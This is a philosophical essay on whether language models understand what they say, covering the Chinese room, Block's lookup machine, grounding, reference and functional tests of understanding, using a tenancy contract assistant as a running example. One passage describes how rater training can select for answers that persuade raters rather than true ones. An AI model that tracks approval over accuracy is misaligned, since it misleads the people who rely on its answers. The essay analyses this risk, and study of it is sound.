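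Searle concedes that if a robot behaved like a person over a wide enough range, it would be rational to credit it with intentionality as long as we knew nothing more about it. He thinks we would change our minds on learning that a formal program explained its behaviour. Some critics object that behaviour is also the only evidence we have that other people understand. Searle replies that he is asking what we attribute to people when we say that they understand, not how we know that they do. He can therefore accept Turing's "polite convention" as a policy about evidence and still deny that performance constitutes understanding.

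### Can syntax be enough?

Rapaport (1987), in *A Computational Theory of Natural-Language Understanding*, thinks Searle's answer to the robot reply would count against people as well. A camera can affect what a robot does only by producing something inside the robot, and eyes affect people in the same way. Suppose meaning requires a link between inner symbols and outer things. If people can have that link, we need a reason why computers can't. If nobody can, it is more useful to treat meaning as a relation among inner symbols, some of which represent words and others the things we perceive. Relations among symbols are syntax, so on this view the right kind of syntax is enough for semantics. Searle treats computers differently because he thinks they lack the brain's causal powers, but Rapaport complains that Searle never says what these powers are.

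Rapaport's proposal came with a program that stored what it read as a network of nodes joined by labelled links. For the program, a word's meaning was the position of its node in the network. The meaning of "bachelor" would be roughly everything the program had read of the form "John is a …", "no women are …s" and "…s are unmarried". To define the word, the program was to search for the statement from which most of the others follow. "Bachelors are unmarried males" is a good candidate because, for example, it implies that John is unmarried, given that he is a bachelor.

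Context can be a poor guide to meaning, though. *An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding* (Roitblat, 2024) gives two sentences about a team that struggles through three quarters of a game, identical except that one ends in "won" and the other in "lost". A learner who had seen only these sentences and relied on context would conclude that the two words mean much the same. Rapaport's network has an advantage over a simple count of neighbouring words because it also records which statements follow from others, and could store the fact that a team that lost didn't win.

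If the rulebook contained such a network, the man in the room could trace its links without learning which symbol means "bachelor". The meanings Rapaport describes belong to the whole system, so Rapaport's argument depends on the systems reply. It also strengthens that reply by explaining what the system has that the man lacks, which the reply alone doesn't do.

### Does the room still resemble the machines?

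Kim argues in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* that the Chinese room gets much of its persuasive power from the picture of someone leafing through a fixed rulebook. That picture rests on two assumptions. The first is that a designer wrote the rules in advance and the symbols have no relations except those the rules state, so "mountain" is no closer to "river" than to any other word. The second is that the system has no access to what it is processing. Both assumptions fitted the AI of 1980. Kim thinks neither fits language models, since training gives them internal representations that reflect some of the world's structure, and they can sometimes report on their own internal states.

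However, Searle said in 1980 that his argument did not depend on the details of Schank's programs. A trained language model is still a long calculation that the man could do with a pencil. For each token (a word or word fragment), a network with a billion adjustable numbers needs about two billion additions and multiplications. At one operation a second, each token would take him more than sixty years, and he would know no more Chinese at the end. Kim accepts that the argument's formal structure may survive, and claims only that its conclusion is less obvious than it once seemed.

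Kim's positive proposal is to stop treating understanding as one thing that a system either has or lacks, and to describe it with three components:

U = (S, M, P)

S (structural) is the degree to which relations among a system's internal states mirror relations among things in the world. M (self-modelling) is the degree to which the system has access to its own internal states, so that its reports change when those states do. P (phenomenal) is the degree to which experience accompanies the processing. Kim gives the Chinese room an S and M near zero but a high P, because the man in the room is conscious. Language models get a substantial S, a limited M and an unknown P. On this reading, the Chinese room shows that consciousness isn't enough for understanding when S and M are missing.

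I doubt the room has this profile. Schank's programs contained a script representing how restaurants work, and the first batch of symbols in the room is such a script, so S should be above zero. The profile also combines the man's high P with the low S and M of the system he is running. If we score them separately, the man knows plenty about restaurants, and the system's P is as unknown as a language model's.

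The split also doesn't answer Searle. He asked whether running a program could be enough for understanding, and Kim leaves open the corresponding question of whether S and M are enough without P. Dennett would say they are, while someone who thinks understanding must be felt would say they aren't. According to Kim, Borg argued in a 2025 paper that the outputs of language models are genuinely meaningful, but that it may make no sense to speak of the models as understanding.

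So the proposal mostly replaces the original question with a different but useful one. Researchers can investigate S and M, and a contract assistant that is weak on one will probably fail differently from an assistant that is weak on the other. The split also challenges Searle to say which component the brain's special powers provide. If it is experience, his argument is about consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that by 2010 he was stating his conclusion in terms of consciousness, and that the original argument doesn't directly support that conclusion.

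### A machine that looks up every reply

Block's argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) requires much less than Searle's. Block argues against the view that intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason at all, is the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. The usual counterexamples to behaviourism, such as an actor pretending to be in pain, don't refute this view, because it is hard to see how anything could perfectly pretend to be intelligent without being intelligent.

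Block describes a machine that acts like an understander and understands nothing. A huge team of programmers lists every conversation that someone could type within an hour and in which at least one party always responds sensibly. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The interrogator then types C, and the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It can continue like this for an hour, whatever the interrogator says. Block thinks the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and any clever pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of.

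Block compares such a system with a man called Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius, but is only copying each grandmaster's moves and playing them against the other. Once we know this, we stop giving Jones credit for the chess. Block argues that our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for misleading performances, so he isn't giving the word a new meaning.

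He says that Martians who thought in a very different way from humans could still be intelligent. Unlike Searle, he says that some systems that only manipulate symbols could be intelligent too. He believes that the machine's processing lacks a certain richness, but admits that he can't say much about what that richness is.

Block's argument therefore refutes only the form of identification that defines understanding by inputs and outputs alone. Zhang and colleagues define it this way, and their definition gives the machine the same understanding as anyone who would give the same replies. Someone who identifies understanding with competence that arises from the right internal organisation can agree with Block. Rapaport could be on either side. He says that any device that implements an algorithm for successfully processing language can be said to understand it, which seems to include the machine,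 but the machine has no network of concepts to supply the meanings he describes. The argument doesn't affect dismissal, because everybody already agrees that the machine works by lookup.

### How big the table would be

Nobody could build this machine. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and conversations of 100 tokens, counting both sides, which is only a few sentences. A table of every possible exchange would need

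50,000¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

entries. There are something like 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, so a table with one entry per atom would run out at about 17 tokens.

Most of those sequences are gibberish, and some designs need less storage. Block describes a version that stores a branching tree, with a single reply to each thing the interrogator might say. If the interrogator types half of the 100 tokens, the tree still needs about 10²³⁵ branches. Block also suggests restricting the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words, but 100 of those words can form about 10²⁹³ sequences. His own rough estimate for an hour of full English is 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings.

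Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. Identifying intelligence with a capacity is a claim about what intelligence is, so a coherent description of something that has the capacity but lacks intelligence refutes it, even if the machine is never built. A defender could retreat to the claim that in our universe, with its limits on storage, whatever has the capacity is intelligent. Block asks why that would be true. If the reason is that only a certain kind of internal organisation can produce the capacity within those limits, then we should identify intelligence with that organisation. I find this argument convincing.

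Dennett proposed a different repair, defining intelligence as the capacity for sensible responses, provided that the system avoids an exponential explosion of search, in which every further step multiplies the resources required. Block points out that this condition concedes that inner processing matters. He also thinks it is hard to state correctly. Requiring a system only to postpone the explosion might admit a more efficient variant of his machine, while requiring it to avoid the explosion altogether might exclude human beings.

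Since no complete table of replies can exist, a long and unpredictable conversation is good evidence that a system is doing something other than looking up whole replies. It is weaker evidence against a hybrid like the one Block imagines, which combines a modest number of stored conversations with some tricks from ELIZA. ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords and turning the user's sentences into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block's hybrid would fit on an ordinary computer and might fool a tester who asked only the usual questions.

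### Would it matter to the user?

Even if both thought experiments succeed, a firm that needs its Chinese letters answered could still send them to the room, because by hypothesis the replies are as good as a native speaker's. Searle doesn't object to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind, and his argument doesn't count against using them to read leases. The more modest thesis, which sets the old question aside, therefore survives. But its defenders can't infer understanding from performance. Unless "understands" just means "does well", a supplier whose assistant does well in a trial can't conclude that it understands leases.

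Roitblat thinks that machines could in principle understand, without consciousness or a biological brain, if they connected words to concepts that work like small theories. He lists signs of understanding that researchers might look for, such as representing causes, or representing objects rather than patterns of pixels. But he advises against using the list as a test, because "Other models may be able to meet these criteria without understanding."

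Such a model may be just as useful as one that understands, depending on what "meet these criteria" covers. In Roitblat's example, two people pass the bar exam, one of them by memorising the answers, and they differ in the same way as Queloz and Beckmann's two students. Someone who has set aside the question of understanding can call the Chinese room just as useful only because the story guarantees good answers to every question.

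Block's machine falls somewhere in between. It can converse as well as its programmers for an hour, but Block accepts that it can't discuss recent events unless they update it. If Parliament changed the rules on notice periods, a lettings agency with such a machine would keep getting the old dates. As with Sloman's stored answers, the agency would have to know how the machine works to predict this.

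Roitblat thinks we can often learn more from a system's mistakes than from its successes. When he asked ChatGPT whether a kilogram of feathers or a pound of lead weighs more, it said they weigh the same, then correctly added that a kilogram is about 2.2 pounds. He found thousands of web pages with the familiar riddle about a pound of each, but only one with his version, which was posted after the model was trained. He concludes that the wording of the riddle controlled the answer. An agency that saw its assistant make this kind of mistake would have reason to check any lease that looks standard but has one term changed.

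## Does a useful system have to mean what it says?

The man in Searle's Chinese room hands out replies about hamburgers without knowing what they are about. The replies are still about hamburgers because the people outside can read Chinese. The contract assistant's answers may likewise get their meaning from the tenant who reads them. She reads that she must give 60 days' notice, takes the sentence to be about her lease, and posts her letter in time. She would probably have been no better off if the assistant had also meant the sentence.

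### Borrowed meaning

A landlord's belief that the rent is due on Friday is about the rent whether or not anyone interprets it, so its intentionality is original. The words "rent due" on his calendar have only derived intentionality, because they depend on people for their meaning. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle argues that any intentionality computers appear to have is likewise in the minds of the people who program them, type into them and read the results.

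Dennett thought nothing has original intentionality in this sense. In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), he describes a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a certain state. A worthless metal disc occasionally does the same, and accepting the disc is a mistake. Someone then ships the machine to Panama, where its new owner keeps it because it accepts quarter-balboas, which have the same size and weight as quarters. The state now indicates a quarter-balboa, and accepting an American quarter would be a mistake. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so what its state is about must depend on the job people give it.

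Searle could accept this about a drinks machine, but Dennett extends it to people. He imagines someone who wants to live until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to look after the capsule in which he will be frozen. The robot will have to find energy, avoid danger and make plans that its builder could not foresee, but on Searle's view, whatever it seems to want or believe is about something only because of the builder's purposes. Dennett points out that biologists can describe human beings in much the same way, as survival machines that natural selection built for genes, and he concludes that if the robot's intentionality is derived, ours is too.

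A follower of Searle can object that natural selection has no purposes, so it has no meaning for us to borrow. Dennett agrees that it has no purposes, and concludes that aboutness can arise without anyone having had it first. They disagree about where meaning ultimately comes from, but people have relied on calendars without settling that question.

A map can guide a walker although it understands nothing. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, gives diagrams, inscriptions and scientific models as other examples of things that have content but no mind. People draw inferences from them, check them for mistakes and act on them together. So a thing can be useful with only derived intentionality, but derived intentionality is not enough to make it useful. Leighton observes that when Pittsburgh gets a new street, somebody has to revise the map. Until then the old map is still about Pittsburgh, but it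 will send some people the wrong way. Similarly, a program that printed "You must give … days' notice" with a random number in the gap would produce sentences about notice periods, but nobody could rely on them.

The walker relies on surveyors, and someone who reads a printed lease relies on whoever drafted it, but nobody has read the assistant's sentence before the tenant does. If the sentence is reliably true, something about the system and its history must explain why. Theories of meaning differ on what connects words to the world, and a buyer can ask whether each proposed connection affects how well the system does its job. If one does, a performance test should be able to reveal when it is missing.

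### Grounding in perception

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition would lead to more Chinese symbols, and the learner would never get from the symbols to anything in the world. Harnad proposed connecting some of the symbols to the ability to recognise things through the senses, so that definitions could supply the meanings of the rest. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and who reads that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can identify a zebra the first time she sees one.

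Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this worry to language models in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English at first, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It copes with small talk. But A later sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's attempt went, and after that begs for advice on fighting off a bear with sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail here, because a useful answer requires connecting the words to real coconuts and sticks.

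The story has turned out to be a poor forecast about language models. The octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, while a language model's training text includes a great deal about bears, and current chatbots give reasonably sensible advice about them. Bender and Koller's conclusion was stronger than the forecast. According to Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Bender and Koller hold that such models are constitutively unable to learn meaning, because the link between language and world is absent from what they learn from. A defender can therefore say that a chatbot's good advice about bears shows only that somebody once wrote good advice about bears. This reply protects the conclusion, but it also implies that an octopus that had read enough could give advice that saves A's life without meaning any of it.

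A model trained on text alone lacks perceptual grounding. This matters when a job involves recognising things, but many jobs don't require it. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) says that he sort of understands the sentence "In the forest, there were elm, ash, and beech trees", though he couldn't identify those trees. A forester would need to identify them, and a test with photographs would quickly show who can. The tenant's assistant deals mostly with things that nobody perceives, such as notice periods and liability. But if she asks whether the stain on her ceiling is damp that the landlord must repair, an assistant that only reads text can't tell, and a camera might help. A functional test therefore works well for perceptual grounding, provided that it tests the particular recognition the job requires.

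### Reference with a history

In the theory Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s, a name refers to whatever people originally gave it to, and later speakers inherit the reference from earlier ones. People today can therefore refer to Napoleon even if they know almost nothing about him or are badly wrong about him. The people who wrote a language model's training text belonged to a linguistic community with the right history. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that the model's words could refer in the same way, as long as the model also counts as part of such a community.

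Kripke also required that a speaker who picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person she got it from. It is unclear whether a language model can intend anything. Most of the replies that Millière and Buckner survey weaken this requirement. Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of the intention, because developers build models to reproduce patterns of past usage. Pepp thinks that mechanical repetition can pass on a name's reference without any intention. Lederman and Mahowald treat language models as a cultural technology whose output inherits its meaning from human writing, but they note that a model can draw a picture out of typed characters and make up a name for part of it, and that this name has no earlier users to inherit a meaning from. They suggest that models may have the necessary intention, in the interpretationist sense that crediting them with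 it gives the most tractable explanation of what they do.

Even without that difficulty, Leighton doubts that the theory extends straightforwardly to machines. Children learn the word "electron" from textbooks and presumably refer to electrons with it. Causal theorists disagree about whether this connection between the word and electrons also survives statistical training on an enormous body of text or "washes out".

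No test of present performance could show whether a system meets the requirement, since two systems with identical abilities might have acquired their words differently. Learning that a system meets it would not reassure a buyer, either. Frankish asked ChatGPT several times where the novelist Balzac was married. It usually said Berdychiv, in Ukraine, which is right, but once it said Paris. If the theory applies to language models, the wrong answer was about Balzac just as much as the right one. The theory is meant to explain how people can refer to things they know little about, so it can't also treat reference as a sign of knowledge.

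### The therapist who never met Alex B.

Chen and colleagues describe a case where a system is equally able to deal with two people but has a history with only one. An AI therapist gets to know a patient, Alex, over a series of sessions. It has never dealt with another woman, Alex B., but she is so similar in the relevant respects that sessions with her would have left it in exactly the same internal state. Some people will want to say that it understands Alex but not Alex B. The precedent is Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical composition. Its inhabitants call that liquid "water", and their word refers to it while ours refers to H₂O, even if nobody on either planet knows enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart.

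Suppose Alex B. took Alex's place at the next session. The system would ask her the same questions and give her advice that suited her equally well, so it would score the same for both women on any test of its replies. Its notes might include the sentence "She is afraid of flying", which is true of both women but is about Alex. The sentence would still be about Alex if a clerk filed it under the wrong name.

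If Alex gets over her fear and mentions it at her next session, the notes change, but if Alex B. gets over hers, they stay the same. The notes match Alex because she caused them to, whereas they match Alex B. by luck. A tester could detect this by repeating the original sessions with an Alex who was afraid of dogs instead and checking whether the notes came out different. Changing Alex B. in the same way would not affect them. Zhang and colleagues' definition of understanding covers only comparisons of replies to the same inputs. This test goes further, but it is still a test of what the system does.

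A functional criterion can therefore use a system's history as evidence that it will keep tracking changes in the person or thing it deals with. It can't capture the fact that the notes are about one woman and not the other. That fact doesn't affect which advice is good today, but it matters when the clinic decides who may read the notes. The clinic can settle that by checking a record of who attended the sessions rather than by assessing the therapist's abilities.

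### What training selects for

A frog's nervous system may go into the same state for a fly and, occasionally, for a bee. According to teleological theories, the state's function determines what it is about. The state is about flies because evolution favoured it for helping frogs catch them, so the frog makes a mistake when a bee triggers it. If the state were instead about whatever causes it, it would be about flies-or-bees, and the frog could never be wrong. Millière and Buckner explain that learning can also assign functions, which makes these theories relevant to language models.

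Learning to predict the next word presumably favours internal states that track features of text, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular. Those states then have a function within language, but not one that obviously concerns the world. Mollo and Millière argue that later training can provide a function that does. When people rate a model's answers partly for factual accuracy, training favours states that contribute to accurate answers, and those states may acquire the function of representing how things are. If this is right, giving a model a camera or a body would be neither necessary nor sufficient for its states to be about the world. Not everyone who accepts the theory for frogs would accept this argument, since Leighton reports that the theory's supporters disagree about whether functions that come from design can ground representation as biological ones do.

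On this theory, what a system means depends a great deal on what its raters rewarded. Suppose the raters for one contract assistant looked up each notice period in the lease before scoring the answer, while the raters for another never saw the lease and preferred confident, clear answers. Training would have selected the first assistant's states for tracking notice periods and the second's for tracking what persuades a rater. The two could easily score the same on standard leases, where the persuasive answer is usually the true one. They would probably give different answers on a lease with a notice period so unusual that the right answer looks like a mistake.

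A functional test cannot establish a model's history of selection, but it can check for the errors that a bad history would cause. The developer's training records are also evidence of that history, and the model's internal states may be too. This theory is the most useful to a buyer of those discussed so far, because it draws attention to the difference between training for truth and training for approval.

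### What follows from what

In Rapaport's network of linked nodes, a word's meaning is its position among other words. This is a version of conceptual role semantics, the theory that a concept gets its meaning from the part it plays in inference. Piantadosi and Hill used this theory in 2022 to defend language models, pointing out that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although neither has a clear referent in the world. People reveal the connections between concepts whenever they write, so a model can learn them from text.

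Millière and Buckner list several problems with the theory. If meaning depends on the whole network, changing any part of it could change every meaning. It is also hard to get from relations among symbols to the conditions under which a sentence is true. Block's 1986 version of the theory also requires the network to connect perceptions to actions. People also disagree about whether a model's statistical associations amount to inferences at all.

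This theory suits functional testing better than the others, because a tester can ask what follows from a given statement. Frankish did this informally with ChatGPT 3.5. After being told that Balzac married in Berdychiv, he asked whether Balzac was in Rome that day, where the bride was, and where a woman called Sally should go to visit the town where her favourite author, Balzac, was married. The model answered all three questions correctly. Frankish says he could have predicted the answers only by crediting it with the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. A lease allows similar tests. Suppose it requires 60 days' notice, which must expire at the end of a month. If notice is given on 10 March, the 60 days end on 9 May, so the tenancy can't end before 31 May. An assistant that quotes the clause perfectly but answers "9 May" has missed what the end-of-month requirement implies.

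However, correct inferences do not guarantee true conclusions. If Frankish had asked the same follow-up questions after the mistaken answer, a perfectly consistent model would have placed the bride in Paris and sent Sally there too. A tester therefore has to check some answers against records such as a register or a lease.

### Use

Wittgenstein's slogan that meaning is use seems to suit a functional criterion even better. Chen and colleagues summarise one extension of it, on which someone understands the word "bottle" if she can use it appropriately in different contexts. A language model already does much of this. But Wittgenstein's own examples also involve action. In one, a builder calls "slab" and his assistant brings him one, so a system that can only reply in text could play only part of the builder's role.

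*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) offers a more demanding reading, which emphasises Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and merely producing results that fit it. A machine can print the right sums without following the rule of addition, because following a rule involves belonging to a practice in which others can correct you and ask you to justify yourself. Fenoglio thinks language models have no position in such a practice. He says that "no behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion", and that this is deliberate.

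So a functional test can show appropriate use but not membership of a practice in Fenoglio's sense, though some of what membership normally brings, such as corrections that last, can be tested. Leighton describes a model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia, apologises when a user corrects it, and may then make the same mistake in the next conversation. A clerk who did that with notice periods would soon lose her job. An agency can check whether corrections last by asking again the next day. If they don't, it can keep a list of known errors and supply it with every question. The list would make the corrections last, but it wouldn't give the assistant any sense of having been wrong.

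### Speaking with an intention

According to Paul Grice, a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends her audience to form a certain belief, to recognise that intention, and to form the belief partly because they recognise it. Leighton's example is someone who shouts "Fire!" in a theatre. If the shout was a nervous tic, the audience may still run for the exits, but on Grice's account the shouter meant nothing by it.

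Language models probably don't have such layered intentions, and Leighton argues that we shouldn't require them of everything that takes part in language. A two-year-old who points at a biscuit and says "want" communicates well enough without them. A passer-by can learn about the weather from a note somebody scribbled absent-mindedly. Besides, when someone asks a model to draft an email, the person at the keyboard has communicative intentions.

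Frankish reaches a similar verdict about the models, although he grants them more to begin with. He adopts Dennett's intentional stance and is willing to attribute millions of beliefs to ChatGPT because doing so predicts its answers. Under this stance, we also attribute the desires that a system ought to have, given its needs. People need each other's cooperation, so they have reasons to inform, warn and persuade. A chatbot has no needs, so Frankish sees no grounds for crediting it with a wish to inform anybody.

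Frankish still has to explain why the chatbot says anything at all, and he compares it with a chess computer. The simplest motive that makes sense of the computer's moves is a desire to play chess. Similarly, the chatbot has a desire to play what he calls the chat game. The game has one player, who receives text from an unknown source and must reply in ways that would count as cooperative in a human conversation: informative enough, truthful, relevant and clear. These are Grice's maxims of conversation, and an instruction can change them, for example by asking for fiction. When ChatGPT says that Balzac was married in Berdychiv, it is making a move in this game, not asserting anything. Frankish calls such systems "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs but only one goal.

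The account fits a chatbot that answers questions about Balzac, but it fits less well when a system does things besides talk. Frankish attributes a wider range of desires to people because their speech is connected to so much other behaviour. By the same reasoning, if an assistant sends the tenant's notice, checks for the landlord's reply and sends a reminder when none comes, we can predict more of what it does by crediting it with the goal of ending the tenancy than with a wish to chat. Millière and Buckner discuss existing "agents" that combine language models with tools and databases, and report Butlin's view that many of them adjust their behaviour to achieve goals. Butlin doesn't think this gives them desires in a full sense, since designers usually specify the goals.

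On Frankish's approach, a functional test can show which desires to attribute to a system, because the right ones are those that best predict its behaviour. Someone who thinks an intention is a particular kind of inner state would disagree. For the tenant, the assistant's lack of communicative intentions matters most when it leaves something out. If a letting agent lists what she must do before moving out and doesn't mention repainting, she can reasonably infer that she needn't repaint, because the agent was trying to tell her what she needed to know. She can infer the same from the assistant's list only if it plays the chat game well enough to include everything important. The agency should therefore count omissions as well as false statements when it tests the assistant.

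### Does "correct" smuggle meaning in?

A critic might say that anyone who applies these functional tests already assumes that the outputs have meaning, although the tests are supposed to work without that assumption. When the assistant prints "31 May", the tester can mark it correct only by taking it as a date and as an answer to a question about this tenancy, because marks on a screen that are about nothing cannot be right or wrong.

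The critic is right about that, but the meaning can come from the user. She asked when she could leave, she reads the answer as a date, and her purpose determines what would count as a good answer. Similarly, in Dennett's example, the owner's purpose determines which coin the drinks machine should accept. The tester needs to know what the output means to the people who will use it (its derived intentionality), but she doesn't have to assume that it means anything to the assistant.

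The user's purpose determines the question, but the lease and the law determine the answer, so wanting to leave on 9 May does not make that the right date. Purposes can also conflict. The landlord might be pleased with an assistant that always recommends a month more notice than necessary, so a tester has to say whose purpose she is testing for.

This reply defends the version of the replacement thesis that sets aside the question of real understanding. It does not help someone who wants to explain meaning itself as the production of correct outputs. That explanation would be circular, because which outputs are correct would be explained by what the user means.

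### Three ways to avoid the dispute

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, defends an explanation of roughly that kind. For Choi, the meaning of a task is the selection and ordering of functions that produces correct outputs for every input. In long multiplication these functions split numbers into digits, add, carry and accumulate. Use the wrong function, or the right ones in the wrong order, and the answers go wrong. Choi distinguishes a system that does this from one that memorises, using a quantity called intelligence density:

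I = log₂ *N* / *C*

Here *N* is the number of independent outputs the system can produce and *C* is the length of its full description in bits. A lookup table needs more bits for every new answer, so its density falls towards zero as the table grows. Choi estimates that the rules for long multiplication take about 800 bits, however long the numbers are. There are about 10²ⁿ pairs of *n*-digit numbers, so log₂ *N* is roughly 6.6*n*. The density is about 0.08 for ten-digit numbers and about 8 for thousand-digit ones. Choi says a system whose density grows without limit in this way knows its domain.

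This neatly separates Block's machine from a system that computes its answers, but as an account of meaning it has the problem the critic identified. The same rules for addition turn 60 and 30 into 90 whether the numbers stand for days or pounds, and the arrangement of functions doesn't determine which. Choi accepts that correctness is relative to a specified domain and writes that "the arrangement plus the domain constitutes meaning; neither alone does." But somebody has to specify the domain, and Searle would say the meaning came from that person. Choi presents the argument as an answer to Searle's claim that syntax is not enough for semantics. It shows that the right syntax is enough for correct outputs, which Searle granted when he stipulated that the room's answers were as good as a native speaker's. Choi leaves the origin of intentionality for separate treatment.

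Fenoglio starts from the view that meaning depends on the receiver. He draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, for whom communication is complete only when a receiver understands an utterance, whatever the sender had in mind. Fenoglio says that in exchanges with language models, only the human receiver enforces correctness, only people are accountable, and people determine an output's practical standing. On this view, a false statement by a model is fluent text that nobody was entitled to rely on, rather than a failure of reasoning.

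This explains why the tenant can use sentences that the assistant didn't mean. But the individual receiver shouldn't be the one who fixes their meaning. If she takes "60 days" to be 60 working days, she has misread the sentence, as Fenoglio's own appeal to shared practices implies. His account also doesn't help in choosing a system, because the three conditions hold regardless of capability. They apply equally to an assistant that is right about 95% of leases and to one that is right about 60%.

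Leighton proposes "irenic pragmatism", which doesn't require choosing a theory first. The rival theories agree that language coordinates what people do and believe, and that speakers respond to one another, repair misunderstandings and accept corrections. Under Leighton's proposal, theorists should add intentions, causal links and selected functions only when they help with the task at hand. Leighton thinks language models already take part in these shared practices. For example, a model that has described the Louvre will switch to Paris, Texas, when the user explains that she meant that city.

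This seems right for the narrow purpose of deciding whether to use a tool, and the theories above support it. The tenant could test for the effects of any requirement that affected performance and ignore the rest. But the core is less neutral than Leighton suggests. Leighton treats it as common ground that language models have no mental states, while Frankish attributes millions of beliefs to them. And someone who follows Grice or Searle would deny that responding and correcting amount to genuine participation in language when nobody means anything by them. Anyone who says these practices are sufficient for meaning has chosen the pragmatist theory, but a reader can accept Leighton's advice about tools without doing so.

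The useful part of the proposal for a lettings agency is its account of when people are entitled to treat a sentence as being about the world. Leighton requires that others can challenge the sentence, that people withdraw it when it turns out to be wrong, and that observation and the results of acting on it can count against it. An agency that prints the clause beside each date and employs a clerk who can overrule the assistant meets these conditions fairly well. If the agency dismissed the clerk and let the assistant write directly to tenants who had never seen the clause, the tenants would have much less reason to rely on the same sentences.

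## What tests would show practical understanding, and how do current systems do?

A lettings agency learns from testing its contract assistant only if the assistant could fail. Asking it whether it understands leases is no use, because it would probably say yes whether or not it did. One right answer about a standard lease isn't much better, since a program that always printed "two months" would often be right.

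In *About Understanding*, Thórisson, Kremelberg and colleagues propose four tests of understanding that are harder to pass by luck. They would check whether a system can predict a phenomenon, achieve goals with respect to it, explain it, and create or re-create it.

Thórisson and colleagues regard prediction as the crudest evidence, because correlation can be enough for it. Someone who notices that umbrellas appear before rain can predict rain, but banning umbrellas would not keep the day dry. Achieving goals usually takes some knowledge of causes, though they warn that a system may also succeed through "hacks" and "back doors". An explanation has to identify the parts that matter and how they are related. Re-creation is perhaps the strongest evidence, because a copy won't work if its builder has left out something essential.

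Thórisson and colleagues hold a model-based account of understanding. They treat the four abilities as evidence that a system's internal models capture the parts and relations of the thing it deals with, not as understanding itself. Someone with an ability-based account can use the same tests and say that understanding is the ability to do all four over a wide enough range of cases.

### One circuit, four tests

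Bieger and Thórisson's *Evaluating Understanding* applies the tests to a small electronic circuit called a full adder. It adds three inputs, A, B and C, each of which is 0 or 1, and outputs the sum as two binary digits. For example, inputs of 1, 1 and 0 give 10, binary for 2. The circuit consists of logic gates. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. Bieger and Thórisson add delays, so a signal takes time to pass through the circuit.

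To test prediction, the tester supplies some values and asks for others. The tester can ask for the inputs given an output, as well as the reverse. If an AND gate's output is 1, both inputs must have been 1. If an OR gate's output is 1, three combinations of inputs are possible, and a good answer lists them all.

To test goal achievement, the tester lets the system control A and B but only watch C. Everything starts at 0, and the system has to turn the last digit of the sum to 1 before time 10 while keeping another point in the circuit at 0. That last digit is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. So if C stays at 0, the system should switch on exactly one of A and B, early enough for the signal to arrive. If a hostile opponent controls C, some delays make the goal impossible for any system, and failure in those cases would not be evidence about understanding.

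To test explanation, suppose an AND gate's input A was already 1, and its output changed to 1 when input B did. A good explanation of the change names B. A printout of every value in the circuit would include the relevant fact without picking it out.

To test re-creation, the tester might provide one AND gate and three NOT gates and ask for an OR gate. The solution is to reverse both inputs, feed them into the AND gate and reverse the result. The output is 0 only when both original inputs are 0, as with an OR gate.

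Without the delays, three inputs have only eight combinations, so a lookup table with eight rows would pass every forward prediction test. The table would not help in building an OR gate. Bieger and Thórisson accept that something without understanding could pass some of the tests, but they think it is unlikely to pass all four.

The agency could adapt them to the earlier clause that requires 60 days' notice, expiring at the end of a month. The assistant should be able to work out when a tenancy ends, and by what date a tenant must give written notice to leave on 31 July. It should also be able to explain why notice given on 10 March can't end a tenancy on 9 May, and to draft a differently worded clause that gives the same dates.

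Failure on any of these tests would need interpretation, because a competent system can still perform poorly. Bieger and Thórisson point out that a system might have an accurate model of a circuit but be bad at reasoning from effects back to causes, or be unable to output more than one possibility. In *Do Machines Understand?*, Thórisson and Kremelberg argue that neither success nor failure at a task shows whether a system understands it, since a system can succeed by following instructions it doesn't understand and can fail for reasons unrelated to understanding.

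### The same request in other words

Most tests check whether a model's answer is right. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) examines what makes a large language model's answers change. For example, a traveller who wants the quickest route to Terminal B might ask for it directly, or might grumble that the terminal is a long way off and ask about shortcuts.

Their definition has two conditions. Let τ(p) be the intent behind a prompt p, and let π(· | p) be the probabilities of the model's possible answers to it. For any two prompts p₁ and p₂:

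- Consistency: if τ(p₁) = τ(p₂), then π(· | p₁) = π(· | p₂).
- Sensitivity: if τ(p₁) ≠ τ(p₂), then π(· | p₁) ≠ π(· | p₂).

A model that gives everybody the same answer meets the first condition but fails the second, while a model that reacts to every change of wording may do the reverse. In a relaxed version, Kunievsky and Evans tolerate small differences and compare the values of answers rather than their wording, so "3" and "three" count as the same.

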